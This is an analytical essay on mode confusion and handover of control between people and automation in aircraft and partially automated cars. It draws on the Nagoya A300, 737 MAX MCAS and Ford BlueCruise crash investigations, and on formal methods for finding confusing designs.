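On the Airbus A310 and A300-600, the pilot's control column moves the elevators, which are hinged to the rear of the horizontal stabiliser, a larger surface on the tail. The autopilot can also tilt the whole stabiliser. If the autopilot is in go-around mode, climbing away from an abandoned landing, and the pilot pushes the column forward to descend, the elevators push the nose down and the autopilot tilts the stabiliser to bring it back up. For a while the two roughly cancel out, so nothing dramatic happens, though the aircraft feels heavy. Meanwhile, the stabiliser keeps moving towards its limit.

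In *Aviation Automation* (1997), NASA researcher Charles Billings describes an incident on 11 February 1991, when a controller told the crew of an Interflug A310 approaching Moscow to go around. The pilot thought the autopilot was raising the nose too far and pushed against it. In most modes a firm push would have disconnected the autopilot, but the designers had disabled this in go-around mode. The autopilot kept trimming the stabiliser nose-up to counter his push until the aircraft reached its selected altitude. The mode then changed automatically, and his push disconnected the autopilot. Because the stabiliser was far out of position, the aircraft pitched up to 88 degrees, almost vertical, and its speed fell below 30 knots. The crew recovered and landed safely.

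A China Airlines A300-600 crashed while approaching Nagoya on 26 April 1994, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission reported in 1996 that the first officer was flying the approach by hand when he accidentally triggered go-around mode. The captain noticed and told him to disengage it, but the first officer did not succeed. The crew then switched on the autopilot, which began to follow the go-around while the first officer pushed the controls forward to get back down to the approach path. The stabiliser moved from 5.3 degrees nose-up to 12.3, close to its limit, and stayed there after the crew disconnected the autopilot. When the captain took over and the engines went to high thrust, the nose rose past 50 degrees and the aircraft stalled.

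The captain at Nagoya had read the mode correctly, but like the pilots in Sarter and Woods's survey who could not get out of approach mode, he also needed to know how to leave it. Pushing on the column was a natural way for the first officer to ask for control, but it gave him only part of it. Preventing a push from disconnecting the autopilot presumably guarded against an accidental knock on the column close to the ground, but it also meant the autopilot could undo whatever the pilot did. In 1993 Airbus had offered a modification that would let a firm push disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode, but China Airlines had not yet fitted it to this aircraft.

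### Partial override

In both aircraft, the pilot overrode one of the machine's functions while another stayed active. Such partial overrides are common and often useful. With partial driving automation, pressing the accelerator may give the driver control of the speed while the system continues to hold the lane, so neither "on" nor "off" describes the car's state well.

The danger of a partial override depends largely on what the two parties are controlling. Speed and steering are separate enough that a driver can usually handle one while the system handles the other. At Moscow and Nagoya, the two functions both controlled the aircraft's pitch, so one could cancel the other. Degani's cruise control shows that the way an override ends can also be dangerous, since the system resumed control of the speed without asking the driver to confirm.

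In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 miles per hour and went through the wall of a house, killing Martha Avila, aged 76. AP's *Fed probe suggests Tesla’s self-driving feature wasn’t to blame in crash* (2026) reports that the driver told police he had the self-driving software on. In a preliminary report in July, the NTSB concluded that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The Reuters account in The Straits Times, *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says*, reports that the board relied on electronic data from the car and gives the speed limit as 48 kilometres per hour (about 30 miles per hour).

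These two statements do not necessarily contradict each other. The NTSB accepts that the driver had engaged the system, called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), before he overrode it. The press accounts are less clear about which functions stayed on afterward. AP and Reuters write that he overrode the system, while Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026) reports that accelerating disabled it. In a car where the accelerator overrides only the speed control, these would be different outcomes, because the system's other functions would stay on after an override but not after the system was disabled.

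Nobody has established why he pressed the accelerator. He said that he had switched the system on while changing the music and then "passed out". Engadget adds that he did not brake in the final minutes, and that authorities found no alcohol in his system. A Tesla executive, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote that the accelerator was still down after the impact. Losing consciousness or pressing the wrong pedal might explain this. He may also have believed that the car was managing its own speed, but the car's data record only the pressure on the pedal, so they cannot show what he believed. The case shows that a driver's account and a vehicle's records can give different impressions of who had control, but it does not prove mode confusion. In July the NTSB and the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, were still investigating. Prosecutors had charged the driver with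 manslaughter, and the victim's family was suing him and Tesla.

### What a safe transfer needs

Ships already have a drill for handing control between a person and a machine. Massachusetts Maritime Academy's *RFPNW Task 1.3.A* gives the steps for changing from autopilot to hand steering. On hearing the order, the student repeats it, switches the mode, tests that the ship responds and then announces, "She's in hand steering." Repeating the order exposes a misunderstanding before anyone touches a control, and the test exposes a failed change of mode. The announcement lets everyone else on the bridge know who is now steering.

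A transfer of control can still go wrong when the two people involved understand each other, as happened on the McCain. The cases suggest four requirements for the system as well as the crew.

The first is a request that names the function to move and the station to receive it. Sanchez's order was clear about this, since he wanted only throttle control moved. But the system allowed an action meant for the throttles, or an accidental touch, to move steering control.

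The receiving station then has to accept control, and the old station should keep control until that happens. Backup manual mode lacked this safeguard. Acceptance would not catch every error, because a hurried sailor can confirm the wrong prompt. But an accidental transfer of steering control would have required two mistakes, one of them by Bordeaux at his own station.

Both stations should then display the result in a form that people there will notice without looking for it. The small green text on the McCain technically showed the result, but a wheel that no longer controls the rudder could instead carry an unmistakable signal showing which station has the steering. That would have given the helmsman a better explanation for the apparent loss of steering than a breakdown.

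A system should not transfer only part of a control without notifying the operators. The order to move "the throttles" covered two shafts and the link between them, but the shafts were transferred separately and the link was lost. A system can avoid this by moving such a group as a unit. If operators need to split the group, both stations should show that the transfer is incomplete and what each one controls. Under this rule, when the pilots at Moscow and Nagoya pushed on the column, the system would have had to give them control of the stabiliser as well, or at least show that the autopilot still had it.

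The McCain accident suggests also checking, before control changes hands, that the new station's setting matches the current one. Control passed to a station whose wheel was not where the helmsman had been holding his, and the rudder moved to match the new wheel. Massachusetts Maritime Academy's *NVIC Method* guards against a similar mismatch by having the student check, before switching to autopilot, that it is set to the course the ship is to steer. A system can prevent such mismatches automatically by starting the new station from the current setting, which process engineers call a bumpless transfer.

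The rule about acceptance needs an exception for emergencies. If the bridge is on fire, sailors at the stern station cannot wait for the helm to agree before they take control. A system therefore needs a separate emergency control for taking over without agreement, but everyday steering should keep the two-person check. The effect of the emergency control must also be unmistakable. On the McCain, the red button brought control to the station where it was pressed, but many sailors thought it sent control to the stern.

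These requirements come from a handful of disasters, not from trials comparing ways to hand over control. Destroyers sailed with the McCain's system for years without a major accident, so the missing safeguards do not always cause a collision. Investigators also can't always tell whether the handover caused an accident. In 2024, a towing vessel pushed a barge into a railway bridge in Virginia, causing $15.8 million of damage. Professional Mariner's *Mate tells NTSB autopilot 'tripped' before tow hit Virginia bridge* reports that the NTSB blamed the mate's loss of control, "possibly" because he made an error in switching from autopilot to hand steering, or because fatigue impaired him.

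### Feeling what the machine intends

A person and a machine can also share a task without a handover, by acting on the same control at once. In haptic shared control, a motor applies force to the steering wheel or control stick, so the person can continuously feel which way the machine is steering without reading a display. A lane-keeping system of this kind calculates a steering angle and turns the wheel gently towards it. The driver can let the wheel move or hold it against the motor, and feels the motor's force in both cases.

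In *Sharing Control Between Humans and Automation Using Haptic Interface*, Griffiths and Gillespie (2005) tested a motorised steering wheel that helps drivers follow a lane. Eleven people used it in a driving simulator that did not move, with and without the wheel's help. With help, they followed the lane at least 30 per cent more accurately, or needed to look at the road 29 per cent less. They also reacted 18 milliseconds faster in a second task, locating a tone. The first two gains are large, but the third would be hard to notice in traffic. A simulator study of 11 people also cannot show how drivers would behave after months with such a wheel.

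The drawback appears when the driver and the system steer differently. A driver who swerves around an obstacle that the system hasn't detected will feel the wheel pulling back towards the lane, and has to overcome this force just when quick steering matters most. Making the motor weaker reduces the conflict but makes the guidance easier to miss, so the designer has to choose how much force the motor can apply before it yields to the driver.

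Operators can also learn less from a force on the controls than they might expect. The first officer at Nagoya felt the resistance in the column and told his captain that he could not push it down. He could not tell from the resistance alone that the autopilot was opposing him, that the stabiliser was moving, or that pushing harder would make matters worse. Feel works best as a supplement to knowing the mode, particularly if a sustained push also disengages the automation.

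### How long drivers need to take over

Drivers who have been doing something else cannot immediately share the steering, so a Level 3 car issues a takeover request when the driver must resume control. How much warning it should give depends on what counts as having taken over.

*Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) pooled 129 studies. On average, drivers first steered, braked or otherwise resumed control about 2.7 seconds after a request to take over, but the averages from individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or doing something that occupied their eyes. They were faster in urgent situations, after practice, and when the request came as a sound or vibration.

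Drivers take over faster when the situation is urgent, and many experiments put an obstacle in front of them, so the overall average understates how long they take without an emergency. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people to resume control in a simulator at 70 miles per hour with no emergency. The median was about four and a half seconds for drivers who had been monitoring the car and about six for those who had been reading. The slowest response took nearly 26 seconds, in which a car at that speed travels some 800 metres. If a warning lasted only as long as the median response, half the drivers would not yet have control when it ended.

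A quick takeover can still be a poor one. In *Take Over!* (2013), Gold and colleagues gave drivers five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with less time acted sooner but generally drove worse. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that drivers' steering took around 35 to 40 seconds to settle after the automation switched off. A sensor may detect a hand on the wheel long before the driver has worked out what the surrounding traffic is doing. Bainbridge's process operators similarly needed time in the control room before they could take over usefully.

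Some drivers will not respond to a takeover request. They may be asleep or ill, and a longer warning will not help a driver who has lost consciousness. The car therefore has to keep control until the driver accepts it, and it needs a safe way to slow down and stop if the driver does not.

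## Why do operators not know what a system will and will not do?

A car can issue a takeover request only if it detects that it has reached one of its limits. If it does not detect the limit, safety depends on the driver knowing about it, and the manufacturer may not have disclosed it. Ford's owner's manual did not say that, above a certain speed, its adaptive cruise control would not slow for a stopped vehicle. Drivers had nothing to react to, because a car that is failing to brake feels the same as one that has no reason to brake. Boeing also did not tell pilots about software that could push the nose of the 737 MAX down, so they had to deal with an action they could not explain.

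### An action the manuals left out

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. When the wing meets the air at a steep angle, called a high angle of attack, these engines add lift that makes the nose easier to pull up than the certification rules allow. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilted the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down. It operated only while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and it relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors.

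Each time MCAS activated, it could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in just under ten seconds. Pilots could interrupt it with the electric trim switches on the control column, which also move the stabiliser, but it could start again five seconds after they released the switches. On earlier 737s, pulling the column back stopped the stabiliser from moving nose-down. Boeing disabled this function for MCAS because a pilot at a high angle of attack might well be pulling the column back. Pilots who had flown older 737s therefore wrongly expected that pulling back would stop the stabiliser, and they had no way to find out that it would not stop MCAS.

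In 2016 Boeing asked the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing reasoned that MCAS would operate only in rare conditions, and that if it misfired, pilots would recognise a stabiliser moving by itself and follow an existing procedure, which ends with switching off the electric trim. Boeing also had a commercial motive. According to the final report of the US House transportation committee (2020), it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted one of them.

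On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 repeatedly triggered MCAS after take-off from Jakarta. The captain countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee concluded in 2019 that the crew had found it harder to respond because manuals and training lacked information about MCAS. It listed this among nine contributing factors, along with the reliance on a single sensor, a wrongly calibrated part and poor records of earlier faults. It also found that an alert meant to show when the two sensors disagreed had not worked. Boeing had accidentally linked this alert to an optional display that most airlines had not bought, so their pilots lacked a warning they had reason to expect.

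The NTSB examined Boeing's assumption about pilots in a separate report that year. Boeing had used a simulator to test how pilots responded to a moving stabiliser, but the simulation did not include the other warnings that a failed sensor sets off. On the real flights, the control column shook to warn of a stall and the speed and altitude readings disagreed, so the crews had to sort out several apparent problems at once.

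Some evidence suggests that the omission was not decisive. The evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. They knew nothing about MCAS, but they switched off the electric trim and landed safely, with the help of a third pilot travelling in the cockpit. Boeing and the FAA had already told airlines about the symptoms and the procedure when an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The crew switched off the electric trim, but by then they were flying too fast to move the stabiliser with the hand wheel, and when they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause but objected that the Ethiopian report had said too little about how the crew handled speed and trim.

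Knowing about MCAS would probably have helped pilots diagnose the problem faster, but it could not have made the system safe. Before the MAX returned to service, the FAA required changes to both the software and the information given to pilots. The revised software compares the two angle-of-attack sensors, activates only once for each high-angle-of-attack event, and cannot move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counteract with the column. The manuals now describe MCAS, and pilots must practise for it in a simulator.

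### An inaction the manual left out

BlueCruise, Ford's partial driving automation, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved highways while they watch the road. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two night-time crashes, eight days apart in early 2024, in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles. The crashes killed three people. In San Antonio, Texas, one Ford hit a Honda in the centre lane at 74.7 miles per hour. In Philadelphia, the other was doing 72.4 miles per hour in a work zone with a limit of 45 when it hit a stopped car and pushed it into another stopped car. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away.

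BlueCruise relies on adaptive cruise control to keep its distance from traffic. At speeds above 65 miles per hour, Ford designed this function not to slow for stationary vehicles, even when the sensors detect them. "Stationary" here means that the sensors have never registered the vehicle as moving, so the term excludes a car that brakes to a halt in front of the Ford. Automotive Dive, citing the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), gives the threshold as 62 miles per hour.

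Ford told the NTSB that it chose the cut-off to avoid false alarms. At high speed a car has to identify an obstacle from far away, where its sensors are least reliable and can register a sign or a bridge support as a stopped vehicle. A car that brakes hard on a highway for no reason can cause a collision behind it. Ford said that the rest of the industry weighs the risk of false detections in the same way.

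The owner's manual did not mention the cut-off at 65 miles per hour. It said that adaptive cruise control "is not a crash warning or avoidance system", which is true but does not explain how it responds to stopped cars. The manual was more misleading about automatic emergency braking, a separate function meant to stop the car when a crash is imminent. It said that the function detected both moving and stationary vehicles up to the car's top speed, although it warned of poorer performance at night. Ford told investigators that it would not expect any current system of this type to brake for a stationary vehicle in conditions like those of the two crashes, but a driver who had read the manual carefully could have expected the car to brake.

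Michael Graham, the board's vice chair, complained at a hearing in March 2026 that carmakers explain the trouble with stationary objects only in a manual that many people never read in full, according to the Associated Press. Even the manual did not mention the cut-off at 65 miles per hour.

### Would telling the drivers have helped?

The NTSB did not name the missing information as a cause of either crash. It attributed the San Antonio crash to the driver being distracted, probably by the navigation screen, because he relied too heavily on the automation. The car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda contributed to the crash. In Philadelphia, the board blamed the driver's impairment from alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, as well as distraction, probably by a phone, and overreliance on the automation. It also faulted the driver's speed, and Ford for letting the system run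 that fast in a work zone.

A driver has to see a stopped car before knowing about the cut-off can help. The San Antonio driver had a clear view of the Honda for about 12 seconds, but he looked at the road for at most about one of the last five. Another driver had just swerved around the same car. At most, disclosing the cut-off could have made him more watchful throughout the trip. The NTSB put the Philadelphia driver's blood alcohol at roughly twice the legal limit, so another sentence in the manual seems very unlikely to have mattered.

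Removing the cut-off might not have saved anyone either. In Philadelphia, the Ford's sensors first registered the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact, and with low confidence. Even without the cut-off, cruise control would have had no time to respond. The equivalent recorder in the San Antonio car stored nothing about the crash, so nobody can tell what its sensors detected.

The NTSB says that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor in the crashes. The evidence for this is reasonable in the San Antonio crash, because the driver had bought the car new, driven it more than 11,000 miles and shown in his messages to Ford that he understood BlueCruise. But he could have understood BlueCruise in general without knowing about a rule the manual left out. The evidence is weaker for the Philadelphia crash, since the board could not interview the driver and says elsewhere in the report that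 it could not establish how familiar she was with the system.

Both drivers may also have assumed that the car would alert them if they were not paying enough attention, and so taken the absence of an alert as reassurance. BlueCruise uses a camera to monitor where the driver is looking and gives an alert after five seconds of looking away from the road, but a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds resets the timer. The San Antonio driver received two alerts in the last half-minute, but in the final five seconds the system classed him as attentive. The Philadelphia driver seems to have held her phone at the top of the steering wheel, where the camera recorded her as watching the road.

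Ford said in a statement, published by ArcaMax and in part by WardsAuto, that the investigation "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that alcohol was a key factor. The first claim is compatible with the board's findings but is a weak defence, because the problem is what the equipment does when it works as designed. The second needs qualifying because the Ford driver had been drinking only in the Philadelphia crash. In San Antonio, the driver of the stopped Honda had been drinking, and police saw no sign of intoxication in the man using BlueCruise.

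In its investigation of BlueCruise and related Ford systems, NHTSA counted 32 crashes and 2,004 reports without a crash. These numbers include many kinds of complaint and do not measure how often the cars miss stopped vehicles. Automotive Dive says that NHTSA's earlier inquiry found four more frontal collisions with stopped or slow vehicles or other stationary objects, two of them in cars equipped with BlueCruise.

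### Where drivers get their expectations

Drivers mostly learn about a system from its name, advertisements, salespeople or the way the car behaves. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, tested what drivers infer from a name alone. Its *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) describes a survey that gave more than 2,000 drivers the names of partial automation systems then on sale, without the makes of car or any description. Each person answered questions about two of five names, chosen at random. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48 per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33 per cent or fewer for each of the other names. Six per cent thought they could safely nap while using Autopilot, compared with three per cent for the others.

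Some of that difference may come from Tesla's reputation, since people who recognised the name would draw on what they had heard about the cars. Many respondents also underestimated Cadillac's Super Cruise, one of the five names in the survey. It allows drivers to take their hands off the wheel, but at most a third of those asked about it thought this was safe. *What's in a name?*, the published study, concludes that a name cannot properly instruct drivers but does shape how they think they should use a system.

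A separate poll by the motoring organisation AAA also suggests that system names mislead drivers. AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey Finds Names of Automated Driving Systems Causing Confusion* reports that 40 per cent of 1,003 American drivers expected systems with names such as Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to be able to drive the car by themselves. Because the poll grouped the names together, it cannot confirm that Autopilot misleads drivers more than the other names do.

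Training has more room to explain a system, but what it emphasizes can easily mislead people even when the content is accurate. Singer and Jenness showed this in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), a study for the AAA Foundation of 90 drivers who had never used partial automation. All of them were trained on the same real system, Super Cruise, under an invented name. Half learned about "AutonoDrive" from material that stressed what the system could do and how convenient it was. The others learned about "DriveAssist" from material that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both versions were accurate and included the important safety information. After the training, the drivers answered a questionnaire, drove about 31 miles on a highway with a researcher in the passenger seat, and answered many of the same questions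 again.

The AutonoDrive group were significantly more likely to believe that the car would respond to hazards such as a construction worker standing in the road, although they had been told explicitly in training that it would not. On the highway, they spent more time with their hands off the wheel and feet away from the pedals. When the system disengaged unexpectedly, they were more likely to take at least five seconds to respond. Many of the differences in belief remained after the drive, and some grew.

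This experiment is the strongest evidence that stating a limit accurately is not enough. The drivers had received the relevant fact minutes earlier and still got it wrong, because the rest of the material gave the opposite impression. The name and the emphasis changed together, so it is unclear which misled drivers more. One supervised drive is also weak evidence of how drivers would behave months later.

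Regular users do not seem to lose such beliefs with experience. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) describes a survey of about 600 owners who routinely used partial automation. Among them, 53 per cent of Super Cruise users, 42 per cent of Autopilot users and 12 per cent of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users said that they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. The three groups also differed in age and sex, so the gap cannot be attributed entirely to the design and marketing of the systems. Super Cruise had the highest figure even though its name had not led many people to expect hands-free driving, so experience of a system that steers without help for long stretches may affect users' beliefs more than its name does.

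The NTSB describes how drivers could remain unaware of what a system will not do. After each uneventful trip, they are more likely to expect the car to cope, and they may never have encountered the rare situation in which it does not. A BlueCruise owner could drive for years without approaching a stopped car at 70 miles per hour.

Ford had some warning that drivers misunderstood such limits. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* draws on company documents from 2018 and 2019. When Ford had more than 40 people try Super Cruise, a quarter wrongly believed the car would correct itself if its steering let it drift out of the lane. In a 2019 test of Ford's own system, 60 per cent believed this. Ford replied that it had since improved the graphics and messages, and that in tests before the launch nearly all drivers understood the critical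 features after one drive. The reports of these tests cover steering and warnings, and do not show whether anyone asked drivers about stationary vehicles.

### Where to state a limit

Every driver sees a system's name, but a name can convey very little about what the system will and will not do. "Assist" may suggest that the driver still has a job, but no name could convey a rule about how the system treats stopped vehicles when the car is traveling above 65 miles per hour. At most, a manufacturer can choose a name that does not contradict the other information about the system.

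A manual can list every limit of a system, but few people see it when they need it. It still matters because trainers, journalists, dealers and rental companies can pass on only what the manufacturer has disclosed somewhere. If the manual is wrong, reading it carefully does not help the driver. Similarly, airlines could not teach 737 MAX pilots about a function that Boeing had not described to them.

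Training can correct a false belief before it causes harm, provided that its emphasis matches its content. Pilots are required to take training, but most car buyers are not, and someone who borrows or rents the car gets none. The effect of training also fades, and a driver who learned about a limit in the showroom may drive thousands of uneventful miles before encountering it.

A display can show the limit when it applies, but drivers may not understand it. In IIHS's other 2019 experiment, 80 volunteers watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a 2017 Mercedes-Benz E-Class and said whether its adaptive cruise control and lane centring were active, and if not, why. Half had received a short introduction to the icons. Almost everyone could tell when the car had detected a vehicle ahead, but most, trained or not, struggled to understand what was happening when a vehicle ahead was still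 out of the sensors' range. Training helped many people notice that lane centring was inactive, although they often could not explain why.

The cruise control icon on that display was green when the car detected a vehicle ahead and grey when it did not. The icon was therefore grey both when the road was empty and when the car failed to detect a vehicle ahead. A driver can easily take grey to mean that the road is empty.

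The remaining option is for the system to refuse to operate outside its limits. Ford already restricts BlueCruise by location, allowing hands-free driving only on highways the company has mapped and approved. The NTSB praised this because it does not depend on the driver remembering or obeying a rule. Ford also caps hands-free driving at 80 miles per hour, well above the speed at which cruise control stops responding to stationary vehicles. Lowering the cap to 65 would remove the mismatch, but the speed limit in San Antonio was 70, and drivers in fast traffic would lose the system where they most want it. Some would switch it off, though that might do no harm, since the NTSB cites an IIHS comparison in which cars with partial automation crashed no less often than similar cars with only crash-avoidance features.

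The car can refuse to drive only because of conditions it can measure, such as its speed and position. It cannot refuse to drive towards a stopped car that it has not detected.

The NTSB's recommendations put little emphasis on telling drivers more. The board asked Ford to keep emergency braking on during BlueCruise, limit speeding and improve driver monitoring, and it asked for federal guidelines for such systems. It did not ask Ford to add the cut-off to the manual. The board argues that expecting drivers to consider the system's sensing limits when they choose a speed "is not an effective safety strategy". That seems right about preventing crashes, but it is a poor reason not to correct the manual, which would cost Ford very little.

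### Limits that depend on confidence

The cut-off for cruise control is a simple rule that Ford could have stated in a sentence. The limits of emergency braking are harder to describe. The system combines camera and radar data, and it brakes only when the software assigns a high enough confidence that a hazard is real. Radar measures the speed of moving objects well, but it can register both an overpass and a stopped car as a stationary object in the road ahead. The camera may distinguish them in daylight but not at night. Confidence also depends on distance, speed and what nearby vehicles are doing, and it changes from moment to moment.

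There is therefore no single speed above which the car will not brake. Braking is likely at 45 miles per hour on a clear afternoon, but Ford did not expect it at 72 in the dark. Between these conditions, braking gradually becomes less likely, and even Ford may be unable to quantify the change. The software can also set different thresholds for different responses. In Philadelphia, it requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds but never requested braking, because a mistaken warning does less harm than a mistaken emergency stop.

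Low confidence is also difficult to display. A car could show a warning whenever it has low confidence in a detection, but on a highway this might mean a warning at every bridge. In the most dangerous case, the sensors have detected nothing, so there is no low-confidence detection to trigger a warning.

Nobody can list everything that a camera and radar will fail to recognise, but a manufacturer can list what its system does, because engineers had to write each action into the software. Boeing could therefore have told pilots when MCAS would act, how far it would move the stabiliser, that it could start again after five seconds, that pulling the column would not stop it, and which switches would.

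A useful statement of such a limit would separate the fixed rule from the uncertain part and describe both by what the driver can see. For the 2022 Mach-E, it might have read: "Above 65 mph, cruise control will not slow for a vehicle that is already stopped. At lower speeds, it may not slow. Emergency braking may also fail to stop for it, especially at night. If you see a stopped vehicle, brake." This is slightly broader than Ford's actual rule, which also depends on whether the sensors had earlier detected the vehicle moving. Drivers cannot know that, and the broader wording would only make them brake sooner.

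Some drivers may take the number 65 as a promise that the car will stop at 64, so the second sentence has to follow immediately. A manufacturer could also state the highest speed at which anyone has tested the function. When Ford built these cars, according to the NTSB, the main American and European safety rating programs tested emergency braking against a stopped vehicle at no more than about 50 miles per hour. Drivers would have learned far more from "Tested up to 50" than from the manual's assurance that the function operates up to the car's top speed, because a function can be switched on at speeds where nobody has shown that it works.

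## Can a confusing design be found before anyone uses it?

Ford's engineers knew about the 65 mph cut-off before the car went on sale, and Boeing's knew how MCAS worked. A designer who has a machine's rules written down can look for places where they differ from what its users are likely to believe. Asaf Degani, the driver who forgot his cruise control, helped to develop a systematic way of doing this for aircraft. *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction* (Degani, Heymann and colleagues, 2000) describes an early version. The method can find real problems, but only for the beliefs that the designer thinks to test.

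### Running two models together

The analyst first describes the machine as a set of states and the events that move it between states. An event may be an operator's action, such as pressing a button, or something that happens by itself, such as the aircraft reaching an altitude.

A second set of states and events describes how the user thinks the machine works. Degani and colleagues call this the user model, and assume that it comes from manuals and training. It can be much simpler than the machine. For example, a driver using cruise control does not need to know which gear the car is in, so the user model can leave out the gears. The analyst also has to specify the task, meaning what the user must be able to do or predict, because this determines which simplifications matter.

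The analyst then describes what the interface shows. The user may be able to recognise an event, be unable to tell it from another, or see no sign of it.

To run the models together, the analyst starts them in matching states and triggers an event in the machine model. The user model changes only in response to what the interface shows. The result is a joint state, which pairs the machine's actual state with the state the user believes it is in. The analyst repeats this for every possible event in each new joint state until no more joint states appear.

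In later work, Degani and Heymann distinguish three kinds of faulty joint state. In an error state, the machine is in one mode and the user believes it is in another. In a blocking state, the machine can make a change that the user model does not include. In an augmenting state, the user expects a change that the machine cannot make.

The comparison also helps to show whether the display or the training is at fault. With Degani's cruise control, it was the display. But a light showing a condition will not help a user who does not know that the condition matters.

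### BlueCruise above 80 miles per hour

The NTSB report on the two BlueCruise crashes describes the system's modes in enough detail to construct a small example. The system has a hands-free mode for mapped highways and a hands-required mode that is not limited to them. In both modes, the car steers and controls its speed. If the driver uses the accelerator to exceed the 80 mph cap on hands-free driving, the system automatically switches to hands-required mode.

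Suppose a driver does not know about this switch and thinks that pressing the accelerator only makes the car go faster. She does know that hands-free mode works only on mapped highways, and the example assumes that the car changes to hands-required mode when it leaves one. The car and her model of it each have two modes, so there are four possible pairs.

| Actual mode | Mode the driver believes is active | How the pair arises | Result |
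|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-free | Hands-free | She starts on a mapped highway | Match |
| Hands-required | Hands-required | The car leaves the mapped highway | Match |
| Hands-required | Hands-free | She accelerates past 80 mph | Mismatch: error state |
| Hands-free | Hands-required | No event in the example leads here | Not reachable |

If the car leaves the mapped highway during this mismatch, she expects hands-required mode, which is already active. The mismatch then ends without her learning that it existed.

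Small changes to her model would produce the other two kinds of fault. If it had no entry for going above 80 mph, the first pair would be a blocking state. If she believed she could switch on hands-free mode on any highway, an unmapped highway would produce an augmenting state.

In hands-required mode, the first warning appears after the system has detected no steering input for 15 seconds. At 80 mph, a driver could travel about 540 metres with their hands off the wheel before the warning.

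The real delay after a switch may be shorter. On the San Antonio driver's trip, two hands-on-wheel alerts appeared as BlueCruise changed from hands-free to hands-required, and each time the system detected his hands within two seconds. The instrument panel also shows a different icon for each mode. If the analyst assumes that the driver notices and understands the new icon, the driver's belief changes when the mode does, and the error state disappears. The NTSB did not attribute either crash to this switch, and both cars were in hands-free mode at less than 75 mph.

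The example leaves out what happens when the car slows below 80 again. A designer would have to write down that rule too and test it against a driver who expects hands-free mode to come back by itself.

### An autopilot and its training manual

Degani and colleagues applied the method to the autopilot of a modern airliner. They worked out its behaviour through extensive simulator flights and took the user model from the manufacturer's training manuals. The pilot's task was to tell, at any moment, whether the aircraft would level off at the altitude set on the control panel.

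As the aircraft nears that altitude, the autopilot automatically enters a "capture" mode and begins to level off. If air traffic control then assigns a different altitude, the pilot dials it in. According to the manual, setting an altitude that the aircraft has already passed cancels the capture, and the aircraft keeps climbing or descending with no set altitude at which to level off. In the simulator flights, however, the outcome depended on the altitude at which the capture began.

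Suppose an aircraft climbing to 27,000 feet began its capture at 26,000 and is now at 26,500. If the pilot dials in 26,200, the autopilot will capture the new altitude, although according to the manual the aircraft should climb without limit. If the pilot dials in 25,800, the aircraft will keep climbing, as the manual describes. No display shows where the capture began, so the pilot cannot reliably tell which will happen. In the joint model, a single event, moving the altitude setting, leads from one state to two different outcomes. In the same analysis, the wheel that sets the vertical speed produced a second ambiguity of this kind.

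Degani and colleagues also found a pilot's report of a surprise with this autopilot. The aircraft was passing 26,500 feet on its way to 27,000 when a controller told the crew to descend to 24,000. The first officer dialled in the new altitude during the capture, and the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet per minute. Neither pilot noticed until the controller asked for their altitude, which was by then 28,500 feet. The report shows that changing the setting during a capture can surprise pilots. It is weaker evidence for the particular error in the manual, because 24,000 feet was below the aircraft and the manual's rule correctly predicted that the climb would continue.

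The display also used one label, "Vertical Speed", both when the aircraft would level off at the set altitude and when it would not. Ford's 65 mph cut-off similarly divides adaptive cruise control into two behaviours, and the division is hidden. An analyst who used Ford's owner's manual as the user model could have found this mismatch before a crash. The task would have had to include predicting whether the car would slow for a stopped vehicle, which an analyst might not have thought to include.

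Degani and colleagues propose using the same reasoning to work out the minimum a display must show. Their example is a machine with four states, one of them dangerous, and three buttons. One button is always safe to press, but the safety of the other two depends on the state. The display only needs to distinguish the first safe state from the other two safe states, rather than show all four states, because the same buttons are safe in both of those other states. This gives the minimum needed to avoid ambiguity, but does not establish that people will notice or understand the display.

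### Searching every sequence by computer

Larger designs need a computer to check them. In model checking, a program explores every state that a model of the design can reach and looks for any that break a given rule. If it finds one, it prints the sequence of events that led there. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) applies this method to an incident from a NASA study of 22 airline crews in flight simulators.

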